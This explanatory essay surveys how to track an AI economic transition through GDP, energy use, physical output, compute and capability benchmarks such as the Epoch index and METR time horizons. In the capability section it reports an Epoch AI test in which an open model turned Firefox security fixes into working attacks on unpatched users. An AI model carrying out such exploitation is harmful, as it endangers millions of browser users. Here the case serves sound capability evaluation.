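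To see why the condition matters, suppose that U is a utility function that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. Homothetic preferences always allow such a function. Shoppers who can buy as much as they like at the going prices will keep adjusting until the price of each good is proportional to its marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. Marginal utilities can therefore replace prices in the spending shares:

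g = (U₁x₁g₁ + … + Uₙxₙgₙ) ÷ (U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ)

Here x₁ is the quantity of good 1 and U₁ is its marginal utility. The numerator is the rate at which utility is rising, since people gain x₁g₁ units of good 1 per year and each unit adds U₁ to their utility. With homothetic preferences, the denominator equals U, so real GDP growth is the growth rate of utility.

Real preferences aren't homothetic. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Any limit on how much people can enjoy a single good also makes their preferences non-homothetic. Someone might prefer a full meal and no music to one mouthful of food and one bar of music. If both options grew a million times larger, they would prefer the one with music, because a million meals are hardly better than a few.

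Without homothetic preferences, the numerator of the formula still gives how fast utility is rising, at least if everyone has the same tastes, but the denominator no longer equals utility. The growth rate still has the right sign at each moment, but its size means little, and adding it up over many years can give strange results.

### Trammell's two-good example

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, constructed a very strange case in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, supposes that everyone's utility is

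u = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ is the quantity of an old good and x₂ the quantity of a new one. Each extra unit of the new good is always worth 1. An extra unit of the old good is worth 1/x₁, so it is worth less the more people have.

At first only the old good exists, and its output grows by 2% a year until each person has one unit. In year 0, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible. Both goods cost the same, and an extra unit of either is worth 1, so people are about to start buying the new one.

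For the next 14 years, the economy's capacity to make each good grows by 30% a year. People don't want more than one unit of the old good while the new one costs the same, so all the extra capacity goes into the new good. With continuous compounding, capacity in year 14 is e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67 units, and people have 1 unit of the old good and 66 of the new one. Real GDP has grown by 30% a year.

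After year 14, productivity in making the old good grows by 100% a year, but productivity in making the new good stops growing. Each time the quantity of the old good doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much and also costs half as much. People therefore keep spending the same amount on it, 1/67 of their budget. They go on buying 66 units of the new good, and real GDP grows by

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

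| Period | Quantity of the old good | Quantity of the new good | Real GDP growth | Growth if nobody had invented the new good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before year 0 | Grows 2% a year | None | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 66 | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | Grows 100% a year | Stays at 66 | 1.5% | 100% |

Real GDP now grows more slowly than it did before the breakthrough, even though output of the old good at least doubles every year and everyone is better off than ever. Over the ten years after year 14, real GDP rises by 16%. Without the new good, it would have risen 22,000-fold, but people would have been much worse off. Even after those ten years, they would have needed another 52 years of 100% annual growth to reach the utility that people with the new good had in year 14.

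Better data wouldn't help. Statisticians often miss part of a new good's value because it goes on sale for less than some buyers would have paid, but Trammell rules out this error by introducing the new good at a price where demand for it is still zero.

The 1.5% figure is still a fair guide to how much the extra output is worth to people within this world. After ten years of explosive growth in the old good, they have gained as much utility as they would have from ten more units of the new good. They started with the equivalent of 67 units, so they gained 15%, close to the 16% rise in real GDP. GDP is badly misleading only as a comparison between this world and the one where nobody invented the new good.

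A forecaster watching GDP would also have seen 14 years of 30% growth, so the example shows that GDP can miss a later acceleration, but not that it could miss the whole transition.

A more complicated model in Trammell's 2026 essay has no slow-growing good. Each good becomes free and unlimited on a particular date. Its output grows faster and faster as that date approaches, but by then people spend nearly all their money on newer goods that are still scarce. Growth in each good's quantity, multiplied by its share of spending, always comes to the same number. Real GDP therefore grows at a constant rate forever, even as one good after another becomes unlimited. Books are a rough real-life comparison. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books instead.

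### Food and string quartets

Real GDP can also depend on the route an economy takes. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) imagine an economy that at first produces only food. Later, someone invents the string quartet. Productivity grows by 5% a year for food and 1% for quartets, and there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy either. As people get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. People are better off with quartets, but real GDP eventually becomes far lower than it would have been if nobody had invented them.

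Trammell's essay also considers what happens if the quartets later disappear. As a rough illustration, suppose that for 50 years food output grows by 5% a year, quartet output grows by 1%, and half of all spending goes to quartets. Real GDP then grows by 3% a year and ends up about 4.5 times as large. In a world that never had quartets, it would have grown by 5% a year and become about 12 times as large. If every musician then quits, real GDP in the first world falls, because the economy loses half of what people were buying. Both worlds now have the same food and nothing else, but the one that once had quartets has less than half the real GDP of the other.

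This couldn't happen if preferences were homothetic, because utility would depend only on what people have now, and real GDP would move in step with utility. Otherwise, real GDP also reflects which goods people were spending on while each kind of output was growing. Trammell and Jones therefore prefer to infer living standards from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

### Countries, decades and possible futures

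Despite these odd properties, GDP works well in practice. People generally live better in countries with higher GDP per person. Booms are generally better than recessions, and most people would rather live in a rich century than a poor one. Trammell accepts all of this, but he claims that GDP is a poor guide to which of several possible futures would be best.

He illustrates the difference with a fixed number of researchers who divide their time equally among all the goods that exist. With one good, its output grows by 5% a year. With two, the output of each grows by 2.5%, and with five, by 1%. People prefer variety, so they are better off in a future with more goods, but GDP grows more slowly there. Within any one of these futures, richer countries have more of everything, recessions are bad, and GDP rises over the decades as life improves. GDP would therefore match living standards in all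 the usual checks, but choosing the future with the fastest GDP growth would still mean choosing the wrong one.

Trammell gives two reasons why new goods might actually slow GDP growth. First, research effort has to cover more products, as in the example. Second, if producers learn mainly by making things, output of a new and expensive good may grow slowly at first because they make so little of it. Neither reason is certain to apply. Output of computer chips, a fairly recent invention, has grown much faster than that of most older goods.

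His forecast for growth is extremely uncertain as a result. He starts from how fast machines could copy themselves if they took over all production. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason to think robots would be slower. That suggests growth six or seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's rate. But nobody knows what people would want in an economy that had already grown a thousandfold. His middle 50% range for the peak growth rate therefore runs from one to twelve orders of magnitude above today's, or from 30% to 3 trillion percent a year if today's rate is 3%.

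He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth rises more than tenfold. The scarce thing might be natural resources, historical artifacts or services that people want only from other people. Some of these limits would disappear if governments banned the scarce thing. A ban on human labour or on renting out beaches could make real GDP growth explode again while making people worse off.

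Combining these possibilities, Trammell gives even odds that growth never rises more than tenfold. These are rough personal judgments, but they pose a problem for definitions of transformative AI based on growth. Tenfold is Cotra's threshold, so a world could change beyond recognition and still have only about an even chance of passing it.

### Is this just Baumol's disease?

In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel argues that the two-good example is basically Baumol's disease, in which slow-growing goods take a rising share of spending. Riedel rebuilds the example without any invention, so both goods are available from the start. Productivity always grows faster for the first good. People buy only that good until they have enough of it, then start buying the second. From then on, GDP growth falls towards the second good's slower rate.

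On this view, the slowdown comes from what people want and is not specific to AI. Economies have been through such shifts before, so the past remains a reasonable guide to how higher productivity will affect GDP. Riedel adds that slow growth after a technological explosion would imply something odd about people's desires, because GDP should grow rapidly as long as enough people want things without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

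Trammell calls the effect Baumol's disease but notes that it differs from the usual version. Economists normally apply the idea to tasks that only people can do, and the standard reply is that growth will explode once machines can do those tasks too. In Trammell's example, machines already do everything, and growth is still slow. Full automation removes the old bottlenecks, but it may also bring new goods that become bottlenecks.

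The remaining disagreement is about timing. Riedel doubts that many products would be impossible to make without full automation, even given unlimited time. If few are, AI would mostly speed up development that was already under way, and GDP growth would rise. Trammell expects AI to change the direction of technology as well as its speed. He adds that at 30% growth the economy would soon be several orders of magnitude larger, so the shift to slow-growing goods only has to happen at some point during that expansion.

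Riedel is right that the mechanism is old, but that makes the historical record less reassuring. Trammell suspects that the constant arrival of new goods helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. If so, the record comes from a world in which GDP growth can stay much the same while technology speeds up.

Still, the two-good example shows only that this is possible. Trammell wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and that they could just as well add to it if their output grew faster than average. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, suggests that much depends on whether the new goods need much human labour. If machines can make them easily, their output probably won't stagnate as it does in the example.

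### Smooth curves and fixed prices

US real GDP has risen about sixfold since 1960, along a fairly smooth curve. Some forecasters conclude that AI will also arrive smoothly, since computers and the internet caused no sudden jump. Wentworth thinks the curve is almost no evidence about this. Goods that become much cheaper lose their weight in GDP, so the curve mainly shows growth in whatever has changed least. Even after a huge jump in AI, things that were no easier to produce, such as paintings by the old masters, would dominate the figures.

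This argument works best when statisticians value output in every year at recent prices. Chain-weighting instead weights a good's growth by its share of spending at the time. If a product takes 5% of spending and its output doubles in a year, it adds up to 5 percentage points to growth that year, even if its price later collapses. Wentworth accepts that rapid growth in one sector can raise chain-weighted GDP for a few years before the sector's share of spending shrinks.

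A smooth GDP curve is therefore weak evidence about technologies that account for a small share of spending, as computers always have. It is stronger evidence that no technology since 1960 has suddenly transformed a large part of what Americans buy. If AI did that, GDP would probably surge, at least temporarily, unless people moved their spending elsewhere almost immediately.

Wentworth suggests that GDP at 1960 prices would give a better idea of how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Nobody calculates it, partly because it is hard to say what a smartphone would have cost then. A worse problem is that fixed prices can give enormous weight to something people hardly value. In Riedel's example, a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make nearly a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, those transistors would be worth billions of times the world economy.

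Trammell's two-good example has the same problem. At year 14 prices, output would grow about 330-fold over the next ten years, while people would value the gain at 15%. Chain-weighting gives 16% growth. In a reply to a comment about Wentworth's essay, Trammell imagines that someone learns to make caviar very cheaply and builds a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices might grow enormously, but the world would not look very different.

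Riedel also considers the reverse approach of asking how many times over a future economy could buy everything that today's economy produces. This avoids a problem with using old prices, which can make growth look explosive by giving too much weight to an unimportant product that has become cheap. But in the long run the answer depends almost entirely on whichever of today's goods has improved most slowly, so an unimportant product can make growth look slow. Riedel concludes that growth can't be measured without considering what people want.

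## The case for tracking energy and physical output

Counting something physical avoids the trouble with prices. A joule of energy is the same amount today as it was in 1800, so comparing energy use across years requires no adjustment for changes in price or quality. Nearly everything people make or do takes energy, which is why Morris put it first in his index.

Energy use can also be compared with the amount available. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts (trillions of watts), and people use about 20. Tracking energy use therefore gives some idea of how much of the available resources a civilization is using, whereas nobody knows the largest possible GDP.

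In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder makes a broader case for tracking physical output. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Once such AI runs factories that build more factories, he expects goods to become exponentially cheaper, which would disrupt the prices used to calculate GDP. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it sells for.

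### The Kardashev scale

The best-known energy yardstick comes from the search for alien life. In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by the energy they use while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), his Type I uses about as much as humanity did at the time, which he put at 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the output of its star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III uses the output of a whole galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

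The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula. If P is the power a civilization uses, in watts, its place on the scale is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

Sagan's version moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts, so humanity no longer qualifies. At today's 2 × 10¹³ watts, K is (13.3 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0.73. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts energy use around 1800 at about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.7 terawatts, which gives a K of 0.58. Energy use has risen about thirtyfold since then, but K has risen by only 0.15. That makes K too coarse for forecasting a transition that may take a few years, and energy use in watts is a better measure.

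To reach Type I, about 10¹⁶ watts, people would have to use 500 times as much energy as they do now. Energy use grew by 2.43% a year from 1965 to 2020, according to *2060* (2022), and at that pace it would take about 260 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take nine years. The heat would become a problem well before energy use reached that level. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels on the ground would avoid much of this heating, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway.

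Companies building AI have recently made moving up the Kardashev scale a goal. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In the filing, SpaceX said the network was needed because of AI's growing demand for data, Fortune (2026) reports. Even if each satellite generated a megawatt, a million of them would produce only about a twentieth of the power people already use, and a few quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

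*A technological capability scale* describes Sharma's "cognitive" version of the Kardashev scale, which multiplies a civilization's power by the fraction it spends on computation and by the number of operations its hardware performs per joule. This addresses a weakness that *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out in the original scale, which gives a civilization that wastes most of its energy the same rating as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computation.

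### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

In a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast physical production could grow if AI and robots replaced every worker but production methods otherwise stayed the same. He calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it makes.

The data come from input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses US tables for 2017 that divide the economy into 398 sectors. Other data show how much equipment and how many buildings each sector has, and how fast they wear out.

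Each sector's output has to cover three things: the goods that other sectors use up as materials, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment for expansion. With no consumption and no foreign trade, this gives

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each sector produces, and g is the growth rate. A contains the materials needed per dollar of output, D the replacements, and B the stock of equipment and buildings. Only one mix of sectors allows all of them to grow together at the highest possible rate, and the calculation finds both the mix and the rate.

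The equation is easier to follow with a single product. Suppose that making $100 worth of it a year requires $85 worth of it as equipment, and uses up $45 worth as materials and $5 worth to replace worn-out equipment. That leaves $50 worth for expansion. The stock of equipment can therefore grow by 50/85 each year, so g is about 0.59.

Binder finds a continuous growth rate of 0.61 per year for the US economy, assuming that labor is free and plants run as they do now. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 ÷ 0.61, or 1.1 years. He finds similar rates for other wealthy countries.

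This is the AK argument again, with real data in place of an assumed value of A. Much of the fast growth comes from reinvestment. In the example based on Jones and Tonetti's figures, an automated economy that invested 20% of its output grew by 3% a year, but it would grow by 35% (0.4 − 0.05) if it invested everything. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the mix of industries, since Binder's economy builds hardly any houses or shops. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

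When every sector grows at the same rate, GDP's weighting problem also disappears. If steel, robots and electricity all double, output doubles whatever weights a statistician gives them. The tables are in dollars, but Binder uses them to trace physical requirements.

### What slows it down

Labor would not be free, because somebody has to build the robots and computers. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they use mostly the same parts as cars, and mass production should make them far cheaper.

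For the computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers, since it can run all the time, while people work about 2,000 hours a year. The server would cost about $425,000, including its share of the data center.

Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times the computing, the economy would double in 2.1 years instead of 1.2. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case.

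The table gives the months needed for output to double as Binder adds each complication to the ones before it. He expects the doubling time of a robot economy to be between those in the last two columns.

| | Plants run as they do now | All plants staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
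| Building takes time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Mining metals is such a small part of the economy that it can become much more expensive without slowing growth very much. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

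An economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow more slowly. Binder estimates that, with day-and-night staffing, it would double every 17 months on nuclear power and every 18 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage. These figures leave out construction delays and consumption. The third row of the table is supposed to allow for replacing fossil fuels, but it gives 12 months for the same staffing, which looks too optimistic. Four hours of storage also wouldn't power a factory through the night. In his August article, Binder says electrification at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

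Construction delays are expensive when everything else is growing so fast, because capital that sits in an unfinished factory for a year could have doubled elsewhere. The table uses an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders pay for materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average wait for buildings were two years, output would take about 17 months to double instead of 11, even with no delay for equipment.

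The last row depends on how much people choose to save. Binder's August article gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He thinks competition would push saving higher, since a country that reinvested everything would soon outgrow one that didn't.

### The first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of factories, mines and machine shops. The US economy doesn't, and in the second part of the series Binder models how long it would take to become one that does. In his model, a planner chooses which sectors to expand while keeping people's consumption at its current level.

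The sectors grow at very different rates during this period, so the weighting problem applies again and there is no single moment when "the economy" doubles. Binder therefore tracks the output of utilities, since making anything takes energy, and considers energy production "probably the best single proxy" for the size of the economy.

Energy production is also the slowest of the important sectors to expand. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes longer because production is already large and power stations require a lot of capital. If plants run around the clock and new ones start work immediately, the first three doublings of energy production take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second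 2.3.

A forecaster tracking energy would therefore see growth of about 17% a year in the first few years after full automation, far above the historical 2.43%. But machinery would already have grown much faster, so orders for machine tools might give an earlier warning.

Binder's model has more than 20 million robots at work by the fourth year. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 16 million in 2030. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits production to about 500,000 a year, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

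### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe a longer process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first stage, AI tells each human worker what to do and how to do it better. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories using current physical technology can copy themselves about once a year. In the third, tiny machines build things on a very small scale and might eventually reproduce in days or weeks.

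The second stage closely matches Binder's result. His model leaves out the first stage, and including it could shorten the transition because industry would already be expanding when the robots arrived. The model also leaves out the third stage, since he keeps technology fixed. In part three he relaxes this assumption a little by letting all plants catch up with the best ones, removing equipment that exists only for human workers, and using cheaper machines that don't last as long. These changes raise the maximum growth rate.

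The agreement on a yearly doubling is little evidence that it will happen, because both estimates assume that machines can do all the work. A comment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly argues that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

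Against the weak-links argument, Binder says that a few remaining human tasks wouldn't hold production back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can do whatever jobs remain, for example that an accountant can repair a crane. In the weak-links formula, workers stay in their current tasks, and with σ at 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold when AI takes over 95% of the economy.

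A bottleneck could also be hidden inside one of the 398 sectors. For example, very few companies can make the machines that print advanced chips, and an average for the whole industry doesn't show how long it would take to make many more of those machines. Binder's growth rates are best read as estimates of what current methods would allow if nothing unusual got in the way.

### GDP per unit of energy

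Output can grow without more energy if people use energy more efficiently. The usual way to track this is to divide GDP by energy use. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2026), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, call the result the economic productivity of energy. For small changes,

Growth in energy use ≈ growth in GDP − growth in GDP per unit of energy

If AI raised both GDP and GDP per kilowatt-hour by 5% a year, energy use would hardly change, and someone who tracked only energy would miss the transition.

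In early industrial Britain, by contrast, energy use grew faster than GDP. Before industrialisation, England and Wales produced about $0.21 of GDP per kilowatt-hour. The spread of coal and steam engines cut this to $0.11, and it recovered only to about $0.13 in the following decades. Energy use had grown nearly twice as much as GDP, so an observer who used it as a proxy for output would have greatly overestimated growth.

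In the advanced economies, GDP per unit of energy has instead risen almost in a straight line for the past 40 years, and it has also risen for the world as a whole. Energy use would now underestimate output growth. A forecaster can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the error has changed direction.

Contucci and colleagues think AI could bring another fall. Engineers built the first steam engines before anyone understood the science behind them, whereas the theory of electromagnetism came before the electrical grid. They think AI is more like steam, since companies are deploying it for profit without a settled theory of how it works.

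The historical evidence for this is thin. Britain is the only clear case of a collapse, and it had plenty of cheap coal, which gave factory owners little reason to save any. Italy industrialised later and saw no such fall. Contucci and colleagues also accept that their recent data can't separate better technology from changes in what countries produce. A country that closes its steelworks and opens banks will get more GDP from each kilowatt-hour even if none of its machines improve.

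Energy statistics normally leave out food, so a country where people do most of the work by hand seems to produce a lot from very little energy. When Contucci and colleagues added 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day for each person's food, the differences between rich and poor countries shrank. The omission would also affect how energy statistics measure a transition to robots, because a robot's electricity adds to recorded energy use, while the food eaten by the worker it replaced was never counted.

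Joules also differ in how useful they are. A coal plant typically loses around two-thirds of its fuel's energy as heat. If solar panels replaced it, a statistic that counts fuel could show energy use falling while factories received as much electricity as before. Binder's automated economy would probably have to make this switch, so fuel-based statistics might understate its growth.

### Intelligence that uses little power

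AI may change a great deal before it uses much of the world's energy. Binder's figures imply that a million servers could do the purely cognitive work of 130 million people. At 12 kilowatts each, the servers would draw 12 gigawatts, or 0.06% of the power people now use. If the work needed 100 times as much computing, as at the top of Carlsmith's range, the share would still be only 6%.

AI could therefore take over much of the world's research and office work with little effect on total energy use. The large rise would come later, when AI started building factories and power stations. Energy use is a reasonable measure of an industrial explosion but a poor measure of the AI advances that would make it possible. It also would not reflect any harm that AI could do with existing industry.

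### Growth without consumers

Binder's fastest-growing economy has no final consumers. Mines supply steelworks, steelworks supply machine shops, and machine shops supply the mines. His model of the transition does include people, but in its basic version their consumption stays at today's level while energy production rises eightfold within five to eight years.

Physical output would still be very informative about power. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival. Binder argues that an automated economy could produce weapons in quantities no ordinary economy could match, and would need few people to make or use them. A small country with robot factories could become stronger than a far more populous one without them.

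The balance of power inside countries could also change. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some leverage over them. Governments funded by oil can often ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation could put every government in that position. High energy use would then be a sign of a strong state, but it would not show whether its people had any share in the wealth.

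Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. The same factories could instead make drones and artillery shells, and the energy statistics might look much the same.

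## The case for tracking compute and AI capability

Forecasters can detect the AI transition earlier by tracking computing power (compute) and what AI models can do than by tracking energy use or GDP. Energy use would rise late, once robots were building factories, and companies have to buy chips and train models long before that. Once the models are trained, customers may need years to change how they work, and much of the gain reaches GDP only after that.

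Compute is also fairly easy to count, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced AI chips. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Total capacity has grown faster, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate too.

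The case for tracking capability rests partly on Jones's point that AI can be dangerous while adding little to GDP. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave security fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack users who had not yet received them. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox, which has over 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. Spending of about $6,000 is too small to notice in GDP, but a test of hacking skill shows the danger directly.

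### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson built a detailed model of takeoff around compute. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He also considered using the time it takes for economic growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. That would be easy to measure, but he decided against it because bottlenecks could hold GDP back while AI capabilities increased very rapidly.

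Cognitive tasks are those people do with their brains or could do remotely, so they make up part of a plumber's job as well as an accountant's. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. The definition therefore depends on what AI could do, not on how much people use it.

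Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI might automate 5% of work through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. About half of the world's $100 trillion of output goes to labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

What links the two milestones is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms. For the largest training run at a given time,

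Effective compute = software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

If researchers find an algorithm that gets the same result with half as much computing, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

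He then estimated how long it would take to close that gap, in several versions.

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Effective compute grows about threefold a year | 8 years |
| More realistic limits on how fast investment can speed up progress | 12 years |
| AI also automates part of research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Median when all the uncertain inputs vary | 3 years |

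AI's own contribution cuts takeoff from 12 years to 5. The median is even lower, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The simulations also rule out some slow takeoffs, because if full automation needs little more compute than people already use, the gap between 20% and 100% automation can't be very large. The results still vary widely, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of one longer than 12.5 years.

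The growth of effective compute is uncertain because estimates of software progress differ so much. Davidson assumed that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Epoch AI's later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Better software alone would multiply effective compute 10,000-fold in about 13 years at Davidson's rate and in about five at the newer one.

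Researchers can count chips, but they have to infer software progress from how well models perform. Effective compute is therefore only partly a measure of inputs, and any flaw in the performance tests carries over into it.

The framework also leaves out training data and delays in putting AI to use. It assumes that enough computing power could have produced human-level AI with the ideas available in 2020. Davidson notes that the framework can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to GDP, but not when AI will become superhuman at deceiving people.

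### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, so forecasters rely on tests. A single test can't show further progress once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, and it can compare models that took different ones as long as enough models took more than one. Epoch uses these overlaps to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is.

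Epoch's capability scores use arbitrary units. As the website Globaia explains, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. A model that scores 165, for example, is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher 29 months later, in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 gained another 24 points in 15 months, reaching 174 in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

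Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can change old scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so forecasters can't use the index to date small advances very precisely.

A single score also hides uneven skills. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the choice of tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) use 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

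### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. It times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in about half of its attempts.

Horizons have grown faster than some well-placed forecasters expected. In January 2026, the longest was about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The next month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded set would take people eight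 hours or more (METR, 2026).

METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. If it continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a full working year of 2,000 hours by the middle of 2028.

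The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would misdate a milestone by about four months, which is small compared with most disagreements about AI timelines. The analysis could not check whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which might bias the growth rate too.

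Equal multiples of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The best models passed the range some time ago, so this affects how we interpret the early trend more than the recent one.

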